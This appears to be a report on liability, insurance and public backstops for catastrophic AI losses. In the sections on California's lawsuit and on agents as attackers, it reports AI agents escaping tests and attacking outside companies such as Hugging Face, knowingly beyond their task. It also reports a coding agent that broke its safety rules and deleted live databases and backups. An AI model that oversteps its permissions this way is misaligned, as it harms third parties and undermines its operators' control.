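Trout's views have moved further. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) used nuclear law as a model and recommended making developers alone strictly liable, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. The paper predicts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear law, arguing that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

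By December 2025 Trout was paying more attention to other reasons for carelessness. Developers are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also benefits its competitors. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurance could help with these problems even when a developer has plenty of money, because an annual premium makes the developer pay now for a harm that may be years away.

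Whether compulsory cover would work depends heavily on its design. Trout thinks requiring many AI businesses to buy about $100 million of general cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and spend little time on each customer. The largest companies would also insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban them from using captives. A single insurer would probably not offer that much, so insurers or the developers would have to form a pool.

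A $2 billion policy would pay only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so the main argument for it is that the insurer would inspect developers and make them safer. Trout argues that strict liability would help, because under negligence rules an insurer with no competitors could save money by keeping the industry's safety standards low. Trout's employer has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund this research.

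### Finding who is responsible, and in which country

Even a developer with enough money may never have to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether Meta is also responsible. The company could blame the model, Meta could blame the company's changes to it, and both could blame a patient who ignored a warning. The patient might need technical records held in another country to find out who is right.

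The patient must also find a court that will hear the case, and the court must decide which country's law applies. Weil points out that if the patient wins, the judgment may be hard to enforce where the developer has few assets in the court's country. If a claimant had an even and independent chance of getting past each of three obstacles (proof, jurisdiction and enforcement), one claim in eight would succeed. The $50 billion developer's expected payment would then fall to about $6 billion, or 0.6% of the $1 trillion of harm.

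Claims would be even weaker if the harm came from many companies' agents reacting to one another, because there may be no single developer that caused it. The European Union has revised its product liability rules, but it never adopted a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made claims easier to prove. Tran adds that most proposals for reform still deal with harm within one legal system.

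### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, avoids most of these obstacles. The company is based in the state, and investigators have documented its agents' attack on Hugging Face in detail. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the case, so it does not depend on a victim proving a loss.

Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging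 Face hack*). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards.

The attack resembles the near misses in Weil's proposal, because it did little damage but revealed a danger that could do much more. Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. These remedies do not include damages for a catastrophe that might have happened.

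The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the two entities would owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents once, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could improve safety more than either penalty. Even a complete victory would not establish that a bank in Brazil could recover its losses from a developer in California.

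### The cover developers can buy

Developers' own insurance would add little to what the victims of a catastrophe could recover. Trout (2025) describes three relevant kinds of policy, which cover faulty technology services, injury and property damage, and cyber incidents. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single claim at far less than the policy's total limit.

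Cover for catastrophes would be expensive even if the law required it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year, enough to fund a full payout every twelve or thirteen years. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, and a policy of that size would cover only 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss.

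## What insurance contracts now cover and exclude

On 27 June 2017 attackers hid destructive malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to an accounting program used by many companies in Ukraine. Ukraine was the target, but multinational firms with offices there also ran the program, and the malware copied itself across their networks. It crippled companies including the shipping firm Maersk, the food company Mondelez and the American drug maker Merck. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The legal disputes that followed still shape how insurers write contracts for software disasters.

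### Merck's claim and the meaning of war

NotPetya infected 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. Insurers had used much the same exclusion for decades, and the judge found that they had not warned customers that it might apply to cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only when military action was involved, not to an attack on a civilian company through accounting software. Several insurers had settled by then, leaving about $700 million in dispute. The rest settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to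 hear the case. Mondelez had already settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. The rulings favour policyholders, but no state's highest court has endorsed them.

NotPetya also led to claims under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Insurers call it silent cover when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk and the insurer has calculated no premium for it. In 2019 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020.

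Lloyd's went further in 2022, requiring new and renewed cyber policies from 31 March 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security. Insurers also had to set out how they would decide that a state was responsible, and whether they would cover computers outside the country under attack. Some of the standard wordings that followed cover those computers and others do not, so whether a company in Merck's position would be insured today depends on the wording in its policy.

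### One wrong payment, three policies

AI has revived the problem of silent cover. Suppose a wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A fraudster sends the agent an invoice with false bank details, and the agent transfers $2 million.

If a fraudster tricks a wholesaler's AI agent into sending money, the wholesaler's cyber insurer might refuse the claim because nobody broke in and the agent used access that the wholesaler had given it. Crime insurance covers theft by deception, but the policy may require that the fraudster deceived an employee, and the agent is not an employee. The crime claim would be even weaker if there were no fraudster, for example if the agent added a zero when paying a genuine invoice. Professional insurance covers what a firm owes its clients for mistakes in its work, so it might pay if an accountant's agent sent away a client's money, but probably not if the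 wholesaler lost its own.

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had broken its safety rules, but it used a valid credential with too many permissions, so there was no intruder to trigger a typical cyber policy.

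Insurers are reluctant to say in general which policies cover AI losses. In September, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four AI loss scenarios, including a deepfake payment fraud and an outage at a critical AI provider, but did not identify which policy would pay in each (Hinton, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, 2026). CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, drew up a grid of six types of AI event and eleven types of policy. It left all 66 squares blank for insurers to fill in, because coverage depends on each insurer's wording (Hinton, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, 2026).

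Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* predicts that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, such as fraud, negligent advice or bodily injury. Policies for those losses may well pay even if they are silent on AI, which helps the customer but is a danger to the insurer. Trout and colleagues find that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced, and an insurer that counts only its cyber policies when it adds up its exposure could miss claims from the same AI failure under its crime, professional and general liability policies.

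### The American exclusions of January 2026

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which insurers can choose to add to a policy, became available on 1 January 2026. The table is based on Verisk's description, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

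| Form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI | Cover it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Commercial general liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Commercial general liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed operations |

Commercial general liability is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. Its products and completed operations coverage pays for harm from goods the business has sold or work it has finished.

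The forms matter more for some catastrophes than for others. If a laboratory released a pathogen after relying on a generative model's faulty advice, CG 40 47 could remove its liability cover for claims by the people infected. The form would make little difference in a market crash, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for purely financial losses. The form also does not apply to separate cyber policies.

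Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that use AI exclusions. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt them, but not all have put them into effect, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) notes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. AIG obtained permission but has no current plans to use the exclusions. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. If each record is one policy, that is a tiny share of American businesses, but a record could also be a form that an insurer attaches to many policies. The filings are better evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI than that most businesses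 have already lost cover.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley proposed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an insurer could invoke this exclusion if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. For example, a warehouse shelf might collapse on a visitor, whose lawyer alleges that a manager had asked a chatbot how much weight the shelf could bear. The insurer could cite that allegation as grounds for refusing to pay, even if it were false.

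### 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of AI threats and insurance contracts. They listed 55 threats, from invented answers to malicious instructions that spread between agents, and 26 insurance products, of which 14 offered AI cover, six were older kinds of policy and six were exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and product, using public material such as insurers' product pages, regulatory filings and press reports. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious classification if doubt remained.

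In 969 combinations, or 68%, the product was irrelevant to the threat or the insurer had taken no public position. Of the other 461, 53% were openly covered, 28% were silent and 20% were excluded. From these results Leung and colleagues sorted the threats into four groups:

- **Openly insured:** several products cover these threats by name or in clear terms. They include invented answers, copyright infringement, biased decisions and model drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes.
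- **Silent:** cover depends on disputed wording, as when employees use AI tools without permission.
- **Excluded:** certain insurers refuse the threat under certain policies, although a customer can often insure it elsewhere.
- **Outside ordinary private insurance:** this group contains three unlike cases. One is an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted material and can send messages out, which makes it so easy to exploit that its owner should redesign it before seeking cover. Another is a company that lies about its use of AI, since insurers have never covered deliberate deception. The third is dependence on a few model providers.

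The comparison covers what insurers advertise, not the contracts they sign. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though conditions in the contract might rule out most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the 53% as an upper bound.

An analysis published by the Geneva Association is much bleaker. CSIS reports that it compared 14 AI risks with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance and found cover available in 13 of 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. The two results are compatible because the Geneva analysis leaves out the new AI products. Not every exclusion means that insurers have withdrawn cover, since patent infringement, for instance, has long required a specialised policy.

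In a companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, Leung and colleagues matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. The number of products that covered a threat had little to do with how often it occurred. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

This is weaker evidence of misplaced cover than it seems, partly because a victim of fraud may go to the police or the press, while a company whose model slowly becomes less accurate has little reason to announce it. The data also count reported incidents without measuring their cost. Still, insurers do not seem to have based their cover on past incidents. They may have started with risks that are easy to define in a contract, and a model's accuracy is easier to measure than a fraudster's skill.

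### What the new AI policies pay for

Munich Re has sold cover for model performance, called aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for a particular model, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. If a lender's screening tool had a maximum error rate of 2% and wrongly approved 5% of applications, the lender could claim without proving that anyone had been negligent or had hacked the tool.

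Other products are closer to ordinary liability insurance. CSIS reports that Armilla covers poor performance, invented answers and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. Coalition, a cyber insurer, pays for a company's response to a deepfake, but the company may still need crime insurance to recover money it sent to the fraudster. In 2024, AXA XL added cover for corrupted training data and some regulatory violations to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which excludes firms that only use ChatGPT.

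These limits may be enough for one company's mistake, but they are small beside the largest claims, such as the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of that amount. EconoFact adds that most AI policies are narrow and include many risks that a customer's existing insurance may already cover, so buyers are partly paying for certainty about what the wording covers.

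An older cyber policy with an added AI clause may pay less for AI claims than its overall limit suggests. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for AI claims.

None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined protects an insurer against simultaneous claims from many customers after a model provider fails, because losses that occur together cost too much to insure. A single customer might still be paid, because some policies don't mention such failures, but a growing number of insurers may exclude them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

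OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other providers have comparable terms. Providers make an exception for intellectual property claims. Under such a cap, a hospital that paid $200,000 for a year's service could recover at most that amount from the provider, even if an AI failure cost it $20 million. The cap also limits what the hospital's insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim can normally pursue the company at fault, but it would usually have no greater rights against the provider than the hospital had.

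### When the attacker is an agent

After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began to review their cyber policies. Most were clarifying the wording and few were adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

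A claim is simplest when someone else's AI agent breaks into the policyholder's systems. Hugging Face had not let OpenAI's agents into its systems, so their entry would probably count as unauthorised access whether or not a person was behind it. It is much harder to decide whether an agent is an attacker when it belongs to the policyholder. Claims Journal describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, but the agent instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. Because the agent had permission to be there, the incident might not count as an attack under the policy. CSIS reports that some security chiefs have been advised to check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might not cover an agent's actions.

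The company that runs the agent has a different problem, because liability insurance normally excludes harm that the policyholder intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, so an insurer might argue that it was deliberate. OpenAI could reply that no employee wanted the attack, and that an agent is a tool whose malfunction is an accident for its owner. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, since insurance law usually looks for a person's intention. It would be weaker if managers had ignored repeated warnings that their agents behaved this way, and such warnings are becoming common. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to CSIS.

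Insurers would struggle to apply war exclusions to an attack that nobody ordered. The exclusion in Merck's case required action by a government or its agents, and the Lloyd's rules of 2022 apply to state-backed attacks. A private company's AI agent that breaks into a foreign bank on its own meets neither test, however much damage it does. An exclusion could apply if a military AI agent went beyond its orders. Standard cyber exclusions since 2022 commonly refer to the use of a computer "by or on behalf of a state", and a court might decide that a government that launched the agent had used it, even if no official chose the target. NotPetya, the malware in Merck's case, probably also spread further than its makers intended.

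Insurers wrote the exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks to avoid the largest cyber losses, but it depends on who is responsible as well as on the damage. An attack that no state ordered could disable a country's payments and still fall outside the exclusion, leaving insurers exposed to losses they may not have planned for. Other exclusions, such as those for failures of power or telecommunications networks, might then protect the insurer, but only if the attack caused such a failure.

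Insurers may add new exclusions for AI. On 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Claims Journal reports that parts of the industry were also discussing exclusions for a failure of one model that harms many organisations, and for a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed.

### The argument over exclusions

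An insurer that cannot measure a risk has good reason to exclude it. Suppose it has sold 50,000 general liability policies, each with a $1 million limit, and a flaw in a popular AI model leads to claims for the full limit on 2% of them. The insurer would owe $1 billion for a risk it never charged for, and might be unable to pay customers whose buildings had burned down. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks" (quoted by CSIS).

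An exclusion also makes an unpriced risk visible. A business that knows it has no cover can buy some, and the insurer that sells it has to calculate a premium. Cyber insurance developed roughly this way, as general policies excluded cyber risks and a separate market grew alongside them. This took about 20 years, however, and Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover but did little to improve their customers' security.

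Exclusions help only customers who notice them. The consultant Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that many firms have lost AI cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). A small manufacturer may have no specialist to explain an exclusion in its renewal papers. If the manufacturer then injures someone and cannot pay, the victim bears part of the loss.

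John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business. Studer argued that when AI merely changes a familiar risk, nobody will be able to separate its effect from the other causes of a loss. If an engineer uses AI to draft a bridge design, changes it by hand and misses an error that makes the bridge collapse, both the AI and the engineer contributed to the loss. A court could spend years deciding whether the damage arose out of generative AI, as courts did with the war exclusion in Merck's case.

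Marsh arranges insurance and so benefits from having more cover to sell, but its objection to broad exclusions is sound. The objection is weaker against an exclusion limited to the failure of a named model provider, which would leave the engineer's mistake covered. Insurers would still need to agree on what counts as a failure, but firms that all depended on the same provider would know in advance that they would have to bear the largest loss themselves.

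## Who could pay beyond the private market

If private insurers exclude the failure of a large model provider, the money for victims has to come from AI developers as a group, from investors or from taxpayers. Other industries have used all of these sources. American nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, investors buy bonds that pay for hurricane damage, and governments back terrorism insurance. These arrangements can be compared by who pays in, what triggers a payment, how large a loss they could cover, whether they make developers more careful, and whether they would pay victims abroad.

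Leung and colleagues suggest judging such schemes by which obstacle to insurance each removes. No scheme can make the losses from a provider's failure independent of one another, but some can bring in more capital or limit how much private insurers could owe.

### An insurer owned by the AI developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues consider a mutual of frontier AI developers a promising way to cover catastrophic risk, and their main model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures American nuclear operators. NEIL pays for damage to its members' plants and for power they can't produce after an accident, but it doesn't compensate the public. An AI mutual meant to protect outsiders would also have to cover its members' liability, which is much harder to predict than the cost of a damaged reactor.

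Mutual ownership gives members a reason to watch one another, since each helps pay for the others' accidents. NEIL insures only operators that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and rates plants. A mutual can also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. A developer that funded it alone would lose $60 million on balance, but the five together would gain $100 million.

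The small number of AI developers limits what a mutual could pay. If five members each promised $10 billion, the mutual would have $50 billion in pledges, but only $40 billion if the member that caused the disaster went bankrupt. A frightening failure could also make it hard for the other four to raise money. Trout and colleagues want traditional insurers and reinsurers to take part, but don't expect them to supply most of the capital.

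Rivalry between AI developers would also make the mutual harder to run. Nuclear operators have often served separate regions, so one could share safety lessons with another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An inspector who worked for a rival could learn trade secrets or delay a competitor's release, so the mutual would need its own staff and strict rules on what they could pass on. Trout and colleagues argue that developers would still police one another because an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island accident would hurt them all. That seems right for a catastrophe, but after a smaller failure at one developer, its rivals might gain customers.

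A mutual could pay victims in any country where a member was liable. The victims would first have to win a judgment or reach a settlement, and they would get nothing from it if the developer at fault had never joined. For example, a mutual of American developers would owe nothing for a disaster caused by a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank's late payment

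A catastrophe bond raises money before a disaster. Investors put, say, $100 million into a trust, and the sponsor, usually an insurer or a government, pays them a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the sponsor takes some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

Catastrophe bonds are attractive because financial markets hold far more money than insurers do, and the sponsor needn't worry that investors will fail to pay. But that assurance is expensive. In the earlier example, a reinsurer could back ten unrelated $10 billion risks with $10 billion of capital, whereas ten bonds would tie up $100 billion. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

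The contract must also define the disaster that triggers payment. If payment depends on the sponsor's actual losses, calculating them can take years, and investors may suspect that the sponsor knows more than they do. If it depends on a published measurement, such as wind speed, the bond can pay quickly, but the measurement may not match the damage.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how strict payment conditions can prevent a payout during a deadly outbreak. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives, to help the world's poorest countries respond to outbreaks. Japan and Germany helped pay the investors' interest. The conditions for a payment included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, continued growth of the outbreak and a 12-week wait from its start. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic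 Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but did not trigger the bonds, because too few of the deaths were in a second country.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The World Bank did not announce that the conditions of its pandemic bonds had been met until 17 April, when the disease had already killed more than 100,000 people. The bonds paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of $3 million each. The conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, as investors had wanted, but they also delayed the money, which is most useful early in an epidemic. Conditions based on death counts also disadvantage countries with few tests, because those countries record fewer of their deaths from the disease.

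The trigger for an AI bond would be harder to define. The length of an outage can be measured, but it is a poor guide to damage. A bond that paid after 48 hours would have paid nothing for the CrowdStrike failure, because the company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. No instrument measures how wrong a model's answers have been. A developer that sponsored a bond on its own service would also control the event that triggered the payment.

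Some economists hope that bond prices would at least show how likely a catastrophe is. If investors demand an extra 8% a year to hold a bond that would lose all its value in a disaster, they presumably think the annual chance of that disaster is below 8%. How far below is unclear, because part of the 8% compensates them for the uncertainty. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to pay to assess the risk before investors would buy.

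The pandemic bonds did succeed in moving money from investors in rich countries to governments in poor ones, under a contract that required no lawsuit. A sponsor can design a bond to pay victims abroad, but someone has to pay the interest every year until the payout is triggered.

### How terrorism insurance came back after 2001

American insurers covered terrorism without charging for it until the attacks of 11 September 2001, then rushed to exclude it. Many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that they could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues report that the loss of cover grounded commercial aircraft and halted large construction projects. They fear that insurers would likewise stop covering AI after a catastrophe.

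Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. The act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, though customers don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). In return, the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses from a certified attack.

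Under the current rules, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the Treasury pays 80% of the rest. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million. The Treasury would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer would pay $300 million in total. The scheme applies only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

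Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the Treasury can later recover some of its spending through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. It has cost little so far because no certified attack has ever triggered it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

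The scheme is also popular. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The Senate passed a different version in September, and the House accepted that version on 8 December, more than a year before the scheme was due to expire. The bill, which would extend the scheme to 2034, then needed only the president's signature, according to *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026).

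TRIA covers some cyberattacks, but it would not cover most AI failures. The law defines terrorism as an attempt by one or more people to coerce the public or influence the government. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, and an attack for that purpose would probably not qualify, however much damage it did. The damage must also occur in the United States, with narrow exceptions such as damage to American aircraft.

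### What the nuclear law promises

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the US nuclear industry pay more of its own losses. After a serious accident, the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Each site must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, now $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays a share, whoever caused the accident.

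*Price-Anderson Act* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, puts this share at up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total. (Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13 billion appears to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023.) A 5% surcharge can bring the total from insurers and industry to about $16.3 billion. Each reactor pays no more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the $15 billion would take more than six years, though Congress could advance the money and recover it later with interest.

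The act does not guarantee government money above the industry's layer, although descriptions of it often include a government layer. According to OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, Congress will review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. The president must propose at least one compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that the damage may exceed the limit. But the statute sets aside no money and names no amount, so victims of a very large accident would depend on a future vote by Congress, which could tax the nuclear industry for the extra cost.

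No accident has tested that promise. The largest set of claims under the act, after the Three Mile Island accident, came to about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

The table applies these rules to a hypothetical $100 billion AI loss, first with the nuclear industry's 95 contributors and then with five AI developers that each pay the same as one reactor.

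| Who pays | With 95 contributors | With five contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The industry, including the surcharge | $15.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $83.7 billion | $98.7 billion |

The five developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the nuclear industry's contribution. The largest technology companies could afford that, but payment for more than four-fifths of the loss would still depend on Congress.

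### Proposals for an AI backstop

Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI, in which private insurers and developers pay first and the government covers the excess. In return, they want the government to set conditions such as security requirements, greater openness and premiums. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or hacking, which no private evaluator could produce.

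Gregory Allen's more cautious proposal, in the CSIS report of September 2026, is that Congress prepare a backstop but delay it until a national database of AI incidents shows which losses are uninsurable. The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. Otherwise courts could spend a decade deciding whether the backstop applies, as they spent years on the war exclusion in Merck's case.

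CSIS describes an AI version with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It attributes these figures to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their own diagram illustrative. For five developers to fund a $30 billion pool equally, each would have to promise $6 billion. The government would still have to pay $69.5 billion of a $100 billion loss.

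The objection that the backstop is a subsidy has merit, because a guarantee has value even in years when it doesn't pay out, just as fire insurance does for a house that never burns. CSIS argues that the backstop will never trigger and will cost nothing if private insurance turns out to be enough, but that leaves out this value. If the chance of the $100 billion loss is 1 in 1,000 a year, a promise to pay $69.5 billion of it is worth about $70 million a year, before any allowance for risk. If developers paid less than that, taxpayers would be subsidizing them.

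A backstop can also weaken a developer's incentive to limit a disaster. If its contribution is capped at $6 billion, the developer saves nothing by reducing a possible loss from $100 billion to $50 billion. Judgment-proof developers, which would go bankrupt either way, already have this problem, but a cap would extend it to companies rich enough to pay more.

In 2024, Trout answered this kind of objection by arguing that governments are already exposed. They can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, so companies can expect a rescue without paying for it. A formal scheme could at least charge companies in advance. But the price would have to reflect the danger, and the government's nuclear fees did not. The statute set a basic fee of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, so the owner of a 3-million-kilowatt reactor would have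 paid $90,000 a year whether they ran it well or badly.

Trout would spend some of the fees from a compulsory AI scheme on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. If developers give a project amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the government tops up the total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no government top-up. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. The formula gives more money to research that many developers find useful, but a company could exploit it by splitting one donation among several false names, so the scheme would need checks against fraud.

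Politics may be a greater obstacle than design. The United States created its terrorism backstop only after the 2001 attacks, and Britain created its own, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market. Congress did pass the Price-Anderson Act before any major nuclear accident, but the nuclear industry needed limits on its liability before it would build reactors, which gave Congress something to trade. AI developers are building without a backstop, so they have little reason to accept new fees and inspections in exchange for one. Voters may also dislike a guarantee for rich companies against a disaster that hasn't happened.

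A backstop may be hard to remove once it exists. Trout recommends an expiry date, so that private insurers take over as they learn to handle the risk. TRIA and Price-Anderson both have expiry dates, but Congress has repeatedly extended them. Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors now runs to 2065.

### Public schemes for a pandemic

In an AI-assisted outbreak, most of the insured parties' losses would come from business closures, and few of them would ever identify a developer to sue. The Geneva Association's *To protect businesses from pandemic risk* (2021) describes four ways for a government to pay for such losses. The government can sell insurance directly to businesses, reinsure private insurers above a threshold, run compulsory social insurance with modest benefits, or hand out cash afterwards. Kai-Uwe Schanz, the association's research head, thinks the last is probably the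 least effective.

Insurers benefit when the state takes the largest losses, but the association makes a good point about advance planning. A scheme with a list of members and agreed payments can send money faster and reward precautions. These schemes pay regardless of what caused the outbreak, so nobody would have to prove that AI contributed. However, they depend on the government's ability to borrow, which poorer countries may lose just when they need it.

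### When the victims live in another country

A national scheme relies on one country's laws and taxes, but most of the harm from an AI failure may occur in other countries. In Lloyd's payments scenario, about two-thirds of the loss fell outside the United States. If a $100 billion AI loss were split the same way, about $67 billion of it would fall outside the United States.

Suppose an American scheme had collected $16.3 billion, as under the Price-Anderson nuclear rules. If it paid only Americans, it would cover about half of their losses. If it paid all victims at the same rate, each would receive about 16 cents per dollar lost, and nearly $11 billion would go abroad. Price-Anderson does allow claims for damage abroad from an accident at an American reactor, but that damage would usually be a small part of the total. Congress might be much less generous if most of the money went to foreigners.

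A scheme that ignored foreign victims would also charge developers too little for the risk they create. In the earlier example, a developer paid a fee of $100 million for a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If a third of that harm were expected at home, a government that counted only domestic harm would charge $33 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would then save the developer less than $17 million in fees, although it would reduce expected harm worldwide by $50 million. Other governments could set up their own schemes, but they might be unable to collect from a developer with few assets in their country.

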